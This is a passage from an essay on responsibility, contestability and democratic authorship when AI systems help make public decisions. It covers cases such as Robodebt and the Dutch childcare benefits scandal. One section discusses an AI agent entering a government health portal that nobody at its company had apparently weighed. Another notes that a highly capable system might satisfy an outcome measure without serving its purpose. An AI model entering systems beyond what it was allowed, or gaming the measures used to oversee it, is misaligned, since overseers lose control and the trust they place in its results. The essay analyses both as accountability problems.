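Offices inherited unexamined rules before they had AI. Walton accepts this but argues that fluent AI makes such rules easier to spread and harder to notice. It also makes blame likely to fall on the wrong person. The anthropologist Madeleine Elish uses the term *moral crumple zone* for an operator who takes the blame for a system she barely controls, much as the front of a car absorbs a crash. Walton's recruiter has plenty of control, but the firm can still dismiss her and hand the same ranking to her successor. The sign-off officer is in a worse position because she has not judged the rule and was not given time to. The paper gives no figures on how often this happens,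 but firms have an incentive to blame the officer, since replacing her costs less than replacing the system.

### Vulnerability to one another

As Walton summarises their 2024 paper, Shannon Vallor and Tillmann Vierkant think the main problem behind the responsibility gap is that AI systems lack the emotional vulnerability on which holding one another responsible depends. A system can't feel the resentment of the people it harms or answer to them. They don't think the main problem is a lack of knowledge or control, since people often lack both and still hold one another responsible.

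Suppose the widow writes back to say that the refusal arrived on the day of the funeral. An officer who reads this may feel ashamed, look at the file again, and read the next widow's file more carefully. A system can produce an apology, but on this view nothing the widow says can hurt it, so she has lost one of the ways people get others to take them seriously.

Vulnerability can also make officials worse at their jobs. An officer who dreads angry letters may favour claimants who write them over quieter ones who need the money more. Many offices keep their staff at a distance from claimants to prevent this. Vallor and Vierkant could reply that even a distant official belongs to a community whose members can reproach her, and that she would care if they did. The claim that AI systems can't be vulnerable in this way is also disputable, at least for future systems.

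Walton partly agrees with this account but places the failure in what the humans do. A vulnerable person may be ready to answer for a decision but have nothing to say, because she never judged it. Both problems occur in sign-off. The officer can feel the widow's anger but can't explain the rule. The minister could have thought about the rule, but the widow's letter will probably never reach her. An office could deal with both problems by having the people who choose its rules read and reply to some of the complaints.

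### The Accountability Horizon

Walton's gap is an avoidable failure by particular people. Tibebu and Shemtaga (2026), in *The Accountability Horizon*, make the stronger claim that in some arrangements of humans and AI systems, no fair division of responsibility is possible. Their April 2026 paper models people and AI systems as agents that influence one another, and sets four axioms for dividing responsibility for an outcome:

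- *Attributability:* only those who causally affected the outcome can have a share. This is narrower than Shoemaker's idea, which concerns character.
- *Foreseeability:* nobody's share can exceed the probability with which they could foresee the outcome, given what they did and knew.
- *Non-vacuity:* at least one share is bigger than some minimum.
- *Completeness:* the shares add up to 1.

They measure how autonomous an AI system is by multiplying two numbers between 0 and 1. The first is how often it acts outside what its human supervisor would approve, and the second is how independent its beliefs are of hers. Let *a* be the lowest such product among the AI systems that belong to a feedback loop with humans, and let *n* be the number of members in the smallest loop. The proof then runs as follows:

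1. Some outcomes depend only on the members of that loop, so by attributability nobody outside it can have a share.
2. To foresee such an outcome, each member would have to predict how the others will react to her and to one another. Part of what the AI systems do depends on beliefs she can't see. Tibebu and Shemtaga derive that no member, including the AI systems, can foresee the outcome with a probability above 1 − *a*.
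3. By foreseeability, no share can then be bigger than 1 − *a*, so all *n* shares together come to at most *n*(1 − *a*).
4. By completeness they must come to 1, which is impossible if *n*(1 − *a*) is less than 1. That happens whenever *a* is greater than 1 − 1/*n*.

In the paper's example of a system near the limit, ten traders and compliance officers work with eight AI trading agents. The smallest loop has three members, so the limit is about 0.667. With *a* at 0.621, each member can have a share of up to 0.379. Three such shares come to 1.137, which is enough to cover all the responsibility. If the agents became more autonomous and *a* rose to 0.7, the shares would come to at most 0.9, and a tenth of the responsibility would belong to nobody. On this model, more audits wouldn't help unless they also made the agents less autonomous.

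The first two steps of the proof require a loop. In another of the paper's examples, 20 elected officials and staff work with four AI systems, one each for drafting policy, summarising public comments, analysing the effects of regulations and handling letters from constituents. The officials review everything the systems produce before acting, and the systems don't react to the officials within the same round of decisions, so influence runs only from the systems to the officials. Since there is no loop, there is no *n* to put into the formula, and the theorem doesn't apply however autonomous the four systems are. Tibebu and Shemtaga conclude that responsibility in arrangements like this can always be divided in full.

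That conclusion goes too far. Their way of dividing responsibility works only if everyone's foresight adds up to at least 1, which they assume. Suppose the officials pass a bill that has a 1% chance of cutting off widows' payments by mistake, and none of the 24 participants can predict the mistake any better than that. By the foreseeability axiom, each can have at most 1% of the responsibility, so at least 76% of it belongs to nobody, although there is no loop.

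The same thing happens without AI. If a drunk driver has a 1% chance of killing someone on the way home, under the axiom he bears at most 1% of the responsibility for a death he causes. Most people would hold him fully responsible, because he could foresee the *risk* and had no good reason to take it. A critic should therefore drop the foreseeability axiom or rewrite it in terms of foreseeable risks. The second step of the proof also looks doubtful for common outcomes. If a system refuses 95% of claims, someone who knows nothing about its beliefs can still expect a refusal and be right 95% of the time.

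Critics could weaken or drop other axioms instead. If completeness required the shares to add up to only 0.9, the limit for a loop of three would rise from 0.667 to 0.7, so the problem would begin a little later. If attributability required only that the group as a whole caused the outcome, the impossibility would disappear. Tibebu and Shemtaga connect this option with Ubuntu and Confucian ethics. Dropping non-vacuity would change nothing, because the proof doesn't use it. Critics could also reject the idea of dividing responsibility into shares. Two people who push a car off a cliff can each be fully responsible, and courts sometimes make each of several defendants liable for the whole loss. This fits Kiener's view that responsibility for AI is abundant.

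Tibebu and Shemtaga also tested the theorem on 3,000 randomly generated collectives, and the results matched it exactly. They acknowledge that this only checks the model's internal consistency. They didn't measure autonomy in any system that people use.

Their warning about loops is still useful without the theorem. If the sign-off system learns from the officer's approvals, the two form a loop. She approves almost everything because the system is usually right, and each approval trains it to decide similar claims the same way. Its treatment of widows could drift far before anybody noticed. Tibebu and Shemtaga suggest designing such arrangements so that AI systems don't adapt to their reviewers within the same round of decisions.

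Even fully dividing responsibility for a decision wouldn't provide a reason for it. The 20 officials could accept equal shares of the blame for a bad savings limit even if none of them had ever thought about the limit.

### The Medicare portal

In June 2026, an OpenAI agent entered a portal of Medicare, Australia's public health insurance scheme. The company appeared at a parliamentary hearing in October. Shoemaker's three kinds of responsibility help show what a company can do in this position.

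Accountability is the easiest to meet. A company can repair damage, pay compensation, accept a penalty and change how its agents work, even if none of its employees intended or foresaw the event. Appearing at a hearing is part of accountability, since it lets legislators question the company and censure it in public.

A company can also accept that an agent's conduct reflects on it. Its employees decide how to train the agent, what access to give it and how closely to watch it. If they knew that the agent might enter a system like this one and thought the risk acceptable, other people can fairly treat the entry as an expression of the company's priorities. Other people would have less reason to do so if the company had taken every known precaution.

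Answerability depends on which decision the legislators ask about. Representatives can give real reasons for releasing an agent or for choosing one set of limits over another, provided that somebody at the company weighed those choices. There may be no such reason for an agent's entry into a government health portal. If no employee considered whether an agent should enter it, engineers can still reconstruct how it happened from records and instructions, but under Anscombe's "why?" test they would be giving a cause, not somebody's reason. The agent may have generated its own rationale, which could be useful evidence of what led to the entry, but no employee acted on that rationale, and the company is free to reject it.

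A representative could also tell a hearing that the entry was wrong, or that it was defensible. Legislators could hold the company to that judgement from then on, but it would not be the reason for what happened in June. Similarly, a minister might first read the savings limit after the widow complains, and decide that it is fair. She then has a reason for keeping the rule, and the widow can argue with it, but it played no part in the original refusal.

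A hearing also partly addresses Vallor and Vierkant's concern, because a representative can be embarrassed in front of legislators. How much this helps depends on whom the company sends. A lawyer who had nothing to do with the agent can apologise, but the people who set its limits can say what they considered and what they missed. If they had thought about government systems before June, they could explain their reasoning and the legislators could judge it.

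## Contestability of what AI decides

A decision is *contestable* if the people it affects can challenge it and a good challenge can change it. An official at a benefits office might have good reasons for counting a widow's insurance money as savings, and might explain them to her politely, but she could still have no way to make the office reconsider. She can't summon anyone for questioning, as legislators can summon a company's representatives to ask about an agent that entered a government portal.

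### What a challenge needs

A claimant's objection can fail at five points, so contestability has five parts:

- *Notice.* She learns that the office has decided, that an AI system took part, and that she can object.
- *Usable reasons.* She learns enough to say what is wrong. "Your claim scored 0.31" gives her nothing to argue with, but "we counted your life insurance as savings" does.
- *Standing.* Somebody has to hear her, or a person acting for her, at a cost she can afford.
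- *A reviewer with power.* Whoever hears the objection can consider evidence the system didn't use, and can change the result.
- *Correction of the rule.* If the objection shows that the rule is wrong, the office changes the rule and reopens other people's cases.

The first four roughly match the steps that *Conceptualising Contestability* (Lyons, Velloso and Miller, 2021) drew from 65 responses to the Australian government's proposed AI ethics framework. Most respondents pictured the complaints procedures, ombudsmen and courts that already review human decisions. They disagreed about whether contestability matters in itself or only as a means to fairness and accountability. This matters in practice because an office that sees appeals as one way of being transparent could drop them and publish an explanation instead.

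The fifth part, collective challenge, is easy to forget because most appeal procedures deal with one person at a time. A widow who sees only her own refusal letter can't tell whether the office made a mistake in her case or refuses every widow with a funeral to pay for. Suzor (2024), in *Contesting the public interest in AI governance*, argues that people need ways to contest decisions collectively, and *Impacted Stakeholder Participation in AI and Data Governance* calls for group rights to contest AI systems.

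Transparency is only one part of contestability, since an office could publish all its software and still ignore every objection it receives. Human oversight is also different, because a supervisor can check decisions on the office's behalf without the widow taking part. Sarra (2020), in *Put Dialectics into the Machine*, argues that the right to contest can't be reduced to human intervention or to a general opposition to the outcome. It requires an exchange of arguments about the particular case, in which the office has to defend its decision as well as describe how it was reached. Consent doesn't replace this right, because it is given before the decision, and a widow with no income is hardly free to withhold it. Even someone who freely agreed to an automated decision may want to contest an error in it, such as a wrong age.

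### Building it in

Almada (2019), in *Human intervention in automated decision-making*, proposes *contestability by design*, which makes the ability to challenge decisions a requirement at every stage of a system's life. He thinks a right to request human intervention after a decision is too weak by itself, because people may lack the information they need to use it and the human may add new biases.

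*Contestable AI by Design* (Alfrink, Keller and colleagues, 2022) sorts such proposals from the research literature into five features of a system and six practices for the people who develop and run it. The features include explanations, channels for requesting human review, and a second automated system that checks the first and flags disagreements. The practices include arguing with affected people about the design before launch. In the benefits office, claimants could have pointed out then that a new widow may already owe her savings to the undertaker. Alfrink and colleagues also recommend recording the inputs, the rules and the state of the model for each decision, because a reviewer may be unable to reconstruct what happened without them. They present the framework as preliminary, so it is more useful as a checklist than as evidence that any of these measures work.

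Legislators also have to choose how precisely to define the right. *The Right to Contest AI* (Kaminski and Urban, 2021) distinguishes four models. A contestation *rule* fixes the steps, while a *standard* sets a general aim and leaves the details open. Either can provide only a procedure or add a substantive right that determines when a challenge should succeed.

| | Rule | Standard |
|---|---|---|
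| Procedure only | US copyright takedowns: a website restores removed material if the uploader objects and the complainant doesn't sue | The EU's right to contest automated decisions |
| Procedure and substantive right | US credit card disputes: the issuer must investigate by a deadline, correct billing errors and not collect the disputed sum meanwhile | The EU's "right to be forgotten": a search engine weighs a person's privacy against the public's interest |

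The credit card model would suit many benefit claimants, who seldom have lawyers, because its deadline and pause in collection don't depend on the office's goodwill. A standard adapts better to unusual cases, but the organisation that made the decision is usually the first to interpret the standard.

### What European law provides

Article 22 of the EU's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) restricts decisions that are based solely on automated processing and have legal or similarly significant effects. An organisation may still make them if it needs them for a contract, if the person consents, or if a law authorises them. When the basis is a contract or consent, Article 22(3) guarantees at least the right "to obtain human intervention", to express a point of view and to contest the decision. A benefits office would normally rely on a law instead. That law must contain suitable safeguards,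 but Article 22 doesn't list a right to contest among them. Someone appealing a benefits decision would therefore depend mainly on their own country's administrative law.

The EU's Court of Justice has made it harder for an office to escape Article 22, which covers decisions based "solely" on automated processing, by having an officer press a key. According to Arthur Cox's *How much information needs to be provided to data subjects*, a law firm's briefing, the Court ruled in a 2023 case about the credit agency SCHUFA that a score counts as an automated decision where a third party "draws strongly" on it in deciding whether to deal with someone. By the same reasoning, a decision that an officer signs off could count as automated too. AEPD's *Evaluating human intervention in automated decisions*, guidance from Spain's data protection authority, recommends examining the human's authority, competence,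 capacity, diligence and independence. An officer who has the authority to decide claims but only a minute and a half for each hardly has the capacity to review them.

On 27 February 2025, the Court of Justice of the European Union strengthened the right to reasons for automated decisions. An Austrian mobile phone operator had refused a customer a contract because of an automated credit assessment by Dun & Bradstreet Austria. According to the Court's *Automated credit assessment* (2025), the explanation must enable the person to understand and challenge the decision. datenschutz notizen's *ECJ judgement on credit scoring* quotes the key requirement, an intelligible account of "the procedure and principles actually applied" to the person's data. The word "actually" excludes a plausible explanation composed afterwards. A company can't refuse to explain simply by claiming a trade secret. It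 must take the claim to an authority or court, which weighs the interests on both sides, according to MLex's *Individuals must get understandable information on credit-score workings, top EU court says* (2025).

Article 86 of the *EU AI Act* adds a right to "clear and meaningful explanations" of the AI system's role in a decision and of the decision's main elements. It covers decisions that rely on most of the systems the Act lists as high-risk, including those that assess eligibility for public benefits. The decision must have legal or similarly significant effects, and the affected person must consider that it harms their health, safety or fundamental rights. Unlike the GDPR, Article 86 applies even when a human makes the final decision. But it does not entitle the person to a review or a new decision.

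It is unclear when people can start using Article 86. The Act's general start date was 2 August 2026, but the Digital Omnibus, an amending regulation published in July 2026, postponed the main obligations for this group of high-risk systems. Cuatrecasas' *Digital Omnibus on AI has been published* gives their new date as 2 December 2027. The postponement covers the first three sections of the Act's Chapter III. Article 86 is in a different chapter, which suggests that it kept the August 2026 date. However, it applies only to high-risk systems, and the provisions that classify systems as high-risk were also postponed. A claimant can argue that she already has the right, but she can rely on it with confidence only from December 2027.

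### Robodebt

From 2015 to 2019, the Australian government used an automated scheme, now known as Robodebt, to find people who had supposedly received too much welfare. Their entitlement depended on what they earned each fortnight, but the scheme often took their annual income from tax records and spread it evenly over the year. Suppose a man earned $26,000 between July and December, then lost his job and claimed benefits from January to June. Averaging gives him an income of $1,000 every fortnight, including the thirteen in which he earned nothing, so he appears to owe money.

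When Australia's Federal Court approved a settlement in 2021, it found that the government had unlawfully claimed at least A$1.76 billion from about 433,000 people and collected about A$751 million from about 381,000 of them.

These people had notice, though it was often confusing, and they had standing to appeal to a tribunal that could cancel debts and sometimes did. The letters made it harder to contest a debt by pressing people to prove that they owed nothing, when the law required the government to prove that they did. Correction of the rule was most clearly missing. As Lyons and colleagues recount, the tribunal overturned debts because of faults in the whole scheme, but the scheme continued. The government conceded that it was unlawful only after a class action began, and by then many people who never appealed had paid.

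Automation caused little of the scheme's error, but it accounted for most of the scale. The scheme used no machine learning, and an officer could have done the averaging on a calculator. People decided to treat the result as proof of a debt. But officers had previously investigated discrepancies themselves, often by asking employers for records. Without that work, the department could go from about 20,000 cases a year to about 20,000 a week.

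### The Dutch childcare benefits scandal

For more than a decade, until 2019, the Dutch tax authority wrongly treated thousands of parents who received childcare benefits as fraudsters. Officials first estimated that about 26,000 parents were affected, but the number of recognised victims later grew well beyond that. Some had only left out a signature or failed to pay a small part of the childcare bill themselves, but the authority reclaimed the whole year's benefit, sometimes tens of thousands of euros. The government resigned over the scandal in January 2021.

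From 2013, the authority used a model trained on past cases to score applications for the risk of error or fraud. One factor was whether the applicant was a Dutch citizen. Amnesty International reported in 2021 that an official reviewed the highest-scoring applications but received no information about why the model had given them those scores.

Many parents couldn't find out what they had done wrong, and the official couldn't find out why the model had flagged a case. Parents could go to court, but until October 2019 the country's highest administrative court upheld the practice of reclaiming the full amount, even though it had the power to change the result.

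Automation explains less of the harm here than in Australia. The model influenced whom officials investigated, and probably made the discrimination more systematic. But human fraud teams also pursued parents, sometimes every customer of a suspect childcare agency. Because officials and judges were responsible for the ruinous repayments, a fairer model would have spread the harm more evenly but not reduced it.

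### Whether reviewers overturn the machine

Both cases raise doubts about human review, as do some figures on how people treat algorithmic results. In 2014 Polish job centres began using a scoring system that sorted unemployed people into three groups, which determined the kinds of help they could get. The Panoptykon Foundation, a Polish digital rights group, found that officers changed the result in about 0.6% of cases. Such a low rate suggests rubber-stamping but doesn't prove it, because reviewers of a very accurate system should also rarely intervene.

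Human reviewers can reject many of an AI system's matches and still accept too many wrong ones. Pete Fussey and Daragh Murray of the University of Essex observed six trials of live facial recognition by London's Metropolitan Police in 2018 and 2019. The system produced 42 matches that they could assess, and officers rejected 16 of them. Of the remaining 26 people, four disappeared into the crowd and officers stopped 22, of whom 14 turned out to be the wrong person.

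In a more encouraging case, staff who answer calls about child neglect in Allegheny County, Pennsylvania, see a computer-generated risk score. A technical fault made some of the scores wrong. Maria De-Arteaga and colleagues (2020) found that staff were more likely to override the recommendation when the score was wrong, although nobody had told them about the fault. They had time to consider the recommendation and other information, including what the caller had said, whereas the sign-off officer has neither unless she opens the file.

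These reviewers also had no objections to work from. An objection can improve review by showing the reviewer where to look, but it helps only those who object. Sarah Myers West surveyed 519 social media users about the removal of their posts or accounts. According to Lyons and colleagues, 230 of them appealed, often without getting instructions or a reply. *Designing for Contestation* (2021) reports that 245 didn't appeal, some because they didn't know how and others because they expected no answer. A low number of appeals is therefore poor evidence that an office is deciding well.

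*Humans in automated decision-making under the GDPR and AI Act* warns that human oversight could make matters worse for the people affected unless someone continually assesses how well it works. The benefits office could do this easily by slipping a few files with known mistakes into the officer's queue each week. If she approved them all, her signature would give claimants false reassurance.

### Can people judge a challenge to a more capable system?

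Better staffing and more time would fix many of these problems, but they may not help if the system is far more capable than anybody who could review it. The objection runs as follows:

1. A right to contest is worth having only if good challenges succeed more often than bad ones.
2. So a reviewer has to be able to tell good challenges from bad ones.
3. To do that, she has to assess the reasons behind the decision.
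4. If the system is far more capable than any human, no human can assess its reasons.
5. So reviewers will defer to the system or overturn its decisions more or less at random, and the right is empty.

Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026) provides the best support for the fourth premise. Rost argues that theories of government have always assumed a rough similarity between the minds of those who govern and those who are governed. He separates two reasons why people may be unable to follow a decision. *Opacity* means they can't see the reasoning, while *incomprehensibility* means they could see all of it and still not follow it. In 2016 the Wisconsin Supreme Court let judges continue to consult COMPAS, a commercial tool that predicts whether offenders will commit further crimes, although its developer wouldn't disclose how it worked. COMPAS is a fairly simple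 statistical model, so the problem was only opacity. Courts and engineers can reduce opacity but can't do much about incomprehensibility, which Rost expects in a system whose advantage comes from reasoning that humans can't do.

Rost's argument is conceptual and concerns a hypothetical superintelligent authority, though he thinks milder versions of the problem already arise. The fourth premise would often be true if such a system existed, but the third is much weaker.

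Aijaz (2026), in *Contesting Artificial Moral Agents*, lists five grounds for challenging a machine that makes moral decisions. A challenger can argue that the machine broke an ethical principle, relied on false or missing facts, can't explain its decisions, produced results that nobody intended, or doesn't let people correct it. Several of these challenges don't require understanding how the machine reasons. For example, a reviewer can establish from the file that the system never received a relevant letter, and someone less capable than the system can still recognize when it has broken a clear rule.

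Other challenges concern values. A more capable system might have interesting views on whether a decent society should count funeral money as savings, but its capability doesn't give it the right to settle the matter. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund's warning against inferring that an expert should be the boss. Aijaz goes further and holds that human judgement must take precedence because ethics is so subjective. That would justify giving reviewers the last word, but it doesn't establish when they should use it. The system may also respond with a prediction that exempting funeral costs would, through a long chain of effects, leave other widows worse off. The reviewer then has to judge that prediction as well as a value, and the objection regains some of its force.

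She can still decide the claim afresh without evaluating the system's reasoning, as some appeal bodies already do with human decisions. Her decision may be less accurate than the system's, but a good argument could persuade her and her decision would stand, so the right wouldn't be empty. The objection therefore works only where people are unwilling to accept any decision worse than the system's. That may be reasonable for the dose of a dangerous drug, but it is less so for a widow's benefit, where much of the disagreement is about what the widow deserves.

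### Three ways to close the gap

A claimant could have her own AI system argue her case. Rost thinks that several systems checking one another might avoid some of the dangers of relying on one, and Alfrink and colleagues' second automated system is a milder version of this. The idea has some experimental support. In *Debating with More Persuasive LLMs Leads to More Truthful Answers*, Akbir Khan and colleagues (2024) had two language models argue for opposite answers to questions about a story that the human judges couldn't read. The judges picked the right answer 88% of the time, compared with 60% without a debate.

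However, the judges lacked information rather than intelligence, and the models could support their claims with verified quotations. Rival systems help in the same way when one can cite evidence such as a receipt on page 14. They help less if nothing a person can check would settle the dispute, because she may then believe the more persuasive system. Hackenburg and colleagues found that false claims persuaded people about as well as true ones. Two systems from one supplier might also miss the same things. If only the office can afford the better system, the debate could leave the widow worse off than a plain form would.

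Outcome checks don't require people to follow a system's reasoning. Legislators can judge a central bank by inflation without understanding its models, and the office could count how many refused claimants lose their homes. Rost objects that this leads to a regress, because people need a measure of good results and then need to know whether that measure captures what they care about. A much more capable system may understand that better than they do, and may learn to satisfy the measure without serving its purpose. This is a serious problem for a single statistic, but people can report that they are hungry without a theory of hunger. The office could keep asking refused claimants how they are, including those the statistics leave out. Outcome checks can still only supplement the widow's appeal, not replace it, because a system that is right about 98% of claims may be wrong about hers.

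The remaining option is to limit what people delegate. Rost suggests using such a system only where people can assess the results. The office could let its system grant claims but not refuse them, or calculate payments but not define savings. This is the most dependable of the three options because nobody has to understand the system, but it would slow decisions down and sometimes make them worse.

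Rost doubts that limits on what a system may decide would hold. Legislators who see it perform well may vote to give it more to do, a crisis may push it beyond its mandate, and the boundaries between policy areas are vague. Each step can be democratic and sensible. A law could make every extension expire unless legislators renew it, though they may renew it without much thought. Limits also have to come early because, as Aijaz points out, a system may make millions of decisions before anybody contests it. Aijaz adds that a problem becomes much easier to contest once it affects a whole community.

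### Contestable, answerable, or neither

Suppose that the AI drafted the savings limit, the legislators adopted it without reading it, and the system refused the widow. She appeals to a tribunal that decides her claim from scratch, pays her, and orders the office to exempt funeral costs and reopen similar cases. The decision was fully contestable. But while the tribunal can answer for its own decision, nobody can tell her why the office refused her, because nobody judged that insurance money should count.

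Decision-makers can also be answerable when their decisions can't be contested. Judges on a country's highest court may spend months on a case and publish the reasons that actually determined the result. This makes them answerable in the sense used here, but the losing side cannot appeal. Contestability is also separate from meaningful human control, since a system can respond faithfully to its operators' reasons even if complaints never change its decisions.

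Ordinary institutions can do badly on one check and well on another. For example, politicians may be able to replace the governor of a secretive central bank. Rost argues that with a radically more capable system, the checks fail together because they all depend on people's ability to evaluate it. An official who can't follow the system's reasons can't honestly adopt them as her own or judge an objection to them. Having a reviewer decide the case afresh protects contestability to some extent, because she supplies her own reasons, but the problem remains for the original decision and for the many claimants who don't appeal.

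Being able to contest a decision doesn't make someone its author. Hundreds of thousands of Australians could have appealed against their Robodebt debts, but that didn't make them authors of the scheme. Claimants help to shape a decision when they appeal and win, but not by merely having the chance to appeal. Likewise, the legislators' power to repeal a rule they haven't read doesn't make them its authors, although it may count towards what Pettit calls control.

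Answerability comes closer to authorship, because it requires that somebody's judgement actually influenced the decision, but it isn't sufficient. An official who adopts a limit for lead set by toxicologists can answer for adopting it without being its author. Even when the answerable person is the author, the wrong person may be answerable. A colonial governor who wrote a tax law himself and could defend every clause would be its author, but the people who had to pay the tax would not.

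## What makes a society the author of its own rules

Colonial subjects can object to a tax their governor wrote, even if it is fair, because they had no part in making it. In *The Social Contract* (1762), Jean-Jacques Rousseau expressed the old idea behind this complaint, that people who are subject to the laws ought to be their author. He thought people remain free when they obey laws they have given themselves, but not when they obey another person's will. He wanted citizens to vote on the laws in person and thought the English were free only while they were electing a parliament.

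The German philosopher Jürgen Habermas adapted the idea to large modern states in *Between Facts and Norms* (1992). On his view, the people who have to obey a law, its *addressees*, must also be able to understand themselves as its authors. He located this authorship in public debate rather than in a single decision by the whole people. Citizens argue in newspapers, associations and meetings, and they are authors to the extent that their arguments reach the legislature and shape what it enacts.

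Both versions face the puzzle of how a single voter could be an author of her society's rules. A poet can change any line of her poem, but one voter among fifty million almost never changes the result of an election, let alone a clause of the tax code.

### Authors and editors

Pettit, who counts not depending on anyone's favour among the conditions for control, begins with the danger that states pose to their citizens. *Domination and Subordination* (Pettit, 2026) defines *domination* as another agent's power to interfere in someone's choices more or less at will. An employer who could sack a worker for her political opinions dominates her even if he lets her speak, because she speaks only with his permission.

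A state taxes and punishes everyone, so it dominates its citizens unless they control it. In *On the People's Terms* (2012), Pettit argued that this control needs both influence and direction. A passenger who grabs the steering wheel at random influences the car but doesn't steer it. Citizens must have an equal share of influence over government, and their influence must push it in a direction they accept. Nobody has to control the law alone, but when a decision goes against someone, such as a plan for a prison on her street, she should be able to attribute it to bad luck rather than a hostile will.

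Elections can't provide all of this, since a majority can use them against a minority. Pettit (2005) observes in *Two-Dimensional Democracy, National and International* that few people would call a country democratic if its courts weren't independent, however good its elections were. He compares the two parts of popular control to writing and editing. Citizens act as indirect authors of the laws through elections, and as editors through lawsuits, protests, public inquiries and individual appeals. Editors write very little but can send a text back.

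In *Democracy*, Pettit (2024) calls "the will of the people" an obscure and dangerous notion. In *The what, the why and the how of democracy*, Pettit (2025) points out that the original Greek word meant a system in which citizens had a good deal of equal power, and that people began to define democracy purely by elections only in the mid-nineteenth century.

This solves the puzzle about numbers, but it relies on a weak sense of authorship. An editor doesn't become the author of a manuscript by rejecting others. If every party adopts a tax code written by the same officials, and citizens object only to the parts that hurt them, the citizens may control the code without having written any of it. Pettit can accept this, because his main aim is to protect people from domination.

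### Joint authorship

Lovett and Zuehl, in *The Possibility of Democratic Autonomy*, think that self-government is also good in itself. They imagine that a reliable deity creates an algorithm that turns information about social conditions into perfectly just laws, and that a country replaces its legislature with the algorithm. The laws improve, and nobody has power over anybody else. Yet Lovett and Zuehl think the citizens have lost something, because they no longer shape their shared life. They extend to politics Raz's idea that an autonomous person is part author of her life.

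Their answer to the puzzle is that people can write things together. A vote for the winner contributes to her victory even if she would have won without it. And when two people agree to paint their house blue and then do so, they are joint authors of its colour, though neither controlled it alone. On the theory of shared intention that Lovett and Zuehl adapt from the philosopher Michael Bratman, a group intends something jointly if:

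1. each member aims at the group's doing it;
2. each has a plan for contributing, and the plans are compatible;
3. most members will do their part only if they think enough others will do theirs for it to help.

The members become joint authors when this intention brings about the result in the normal way, but not when a third party keeps arranging the world to match their wishes. Their aims must also be authentic, and they must have had several decent options that really differed. The labourers who built the pyramids fail this last condition, because anyone who tried to organise them to build something else would have risked execution.

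Lovett and Zuehl argue that even one voter in 300 million can be an author of the rules, because the measure of authorship is how much the *joint* intention achieves, and an intention shared by millions often achieves a lot. A single citizen needs only some influence, like one atom in a brick that breaks a window. Oddly, this makes someone who votes as much an author as anyone on the winning side, while her like-minded neighbour who stays at home is not an author at all, even though neither would have changed the result. Lovett and Zuehl accept that apathetic citizens miss out. On their account, a voter seems to gain a part in a common achievement but very little power over it.

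It is also hard to show that voters share the right intention. Lovett and Zuehl suppose that many Democrats voted for Franklin Roosevelt in 1932 to create Social Security, the American pension scheme that Congress passed in 1935. But the party's 1932 platform proposed old-age insurance under state laws, not a federal scheme. The voters of 1936 have a better claim to authorship of the scheme's survival, since they re-elected Roosevelt over an opponent who attacked it.

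People on the losing side author less, but they may have won earlier elections, and they may share the broad aim behind a policy whose details they dislike. Britons who disagree about whether to spend £190 billion or £200 billion on the National Health Service can still jointly author its existence. Lovett and Zuehl concede that a permanent minority has little share in self-government.

### Makers and takers

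In *Decolonization and Self-Determination*, Stilz (2015) looks for authorship in how people sustain institutions as well as in how they vote. Citizens are *takers* of the protection institutions provide, but they also have an interest in being *makers* of those institutions. Stilz imagines that France overthrew Muammar Gaddafi in 2011, annexed Libya, governed it justly and gave every Libyan the same vote as a French citizen. She thinks the Libyans would still have a complaint, because they had not agreed to join France. A referendum on the annexation across both countries would not resolve it, because the French would greatly outnumber the Libyans.

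A state exists only because people keep it going by obeying its laws, paying taxes and cooperating with its officials, mostly in the expectation that others will do the same. Stilz regards this as joint action on a very large scale. If citizens take part willingly, the state is their common creation. She sets two main conditions. The state must protect basic rights, including the freedom to form and express political opinions, and most citizens must actually affirm their cooperation. Support that comes from fear or indoctrination doesn't count. She doesn't require full democracy, although it makes it easier to tell whether support is authentic.

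Members of a society can have ordinary disagreements and still author its rules in this sense. Stilz says she would rather lose a vote among her colleagues about whom to hire than have the dean impose the candidate she preferred. But some people have no such attachment to their state. Albert Einstein reportedly compared his allegiance to a government with his relationship with a life insurance company. Stilz concedes that if most citizens felt this way, they would have much weaker objections to a just empire.

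The political theorist David Miller argues that theories of this kind face a dilemma. If culture defines a people, the theory becomes a version of nationalism. If a people exists only where individuals affirm their government, self-determination comes to depend on individual choice. He thinks such theories tacitly rely on the political identities they claim to do without. Another difficulty is that people can sustain something without shaping it, as a congregation can sing a hymn for centuries without having written any of it. Stilz's account better explains how a state can belong to its citizens than how they could author a particular law.

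### Equality without self-rule

Kolodny (2014), in *Rule Over None II*, denies that democracy gets its value from realising a kind of self-government. A citizen has a say in the group's decisions but doesn't make them herself. Kolodny cares instead that nobody ranks below anybody else. As Pettit summarises Kolodny's later book, a person can be another's inferior because the other has power over her, has more power than she does in general, or enjoys a higher status without good reason. This relation holds only between individual people, so Kolodny sees no inferiority in being subject to a collective body.

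This explains very well what was wrong with denying women the vote. Each woman lost only a tiny chance of deciding an election, but the law placed all of them below men. It explains less well why people should have political power at all. Lovett and Zuehl object that citizens could also be equal if none of them had any power, as under the deity's algorithm. Kolodny could reply that people need power for practical reasons, such as correcting mistakes, and that we can't trust our intuitions about a case as far-fetched as a machine that never makes any.

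Equality may also need further defence. In *What's Wrong with Social Hierarchy?*, Sharp (2024) questions whether Kolodny has adequately explained why hierarchies are objectionable in themselves. Lovett and Zuehl think both equality and self-rule matter, and that a society can have one without the other. For example, if educated people had extra votes, as John Stuart Mill proposed, citizens would be unequal but could still share in making the laws.

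### Four hard cases

In a colony with fair courts and good laws, the subjects can edit the laws to some extent through the courts, but on Pettit's view the colonial power still dominates them if it can close the courts whenever it likes. The laws also don't express the subjects' joint aims, and the rulers rank above the ruled. Stilz's verdict depends on whether the subjects themselves accept the arrangement. Ireland elected members of the British parliament, but many of its people never accepted the union. Hawaiians also came under foreign rule by force, yet when they eventually voted on statehood, more than nine in ten were in favour. Even a colony without full voting rights could meet Stilz's conditions if its people could speak freely and willingly supported the arrangement. They would then be authors of the arrangement, but hardly of the particular laws made under it, such as tax laws.

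The British government sets an inflation target, and a committee at the independent Bank of England sets interest rates to meet it. Ministers might otherwise cut rates just before an election. In *Depoliticizing Democracy* (2004), Pettit argues that good public deliberation requires taking some decisions out of politics, and that this is compatible with a democracy in which people both vote and contest decisions. The technology-ethics institute IEET calls the argument a paradox because people protect their control by giving up some of it, for instance to keep decisions away from politicians who need lobbyists' money.

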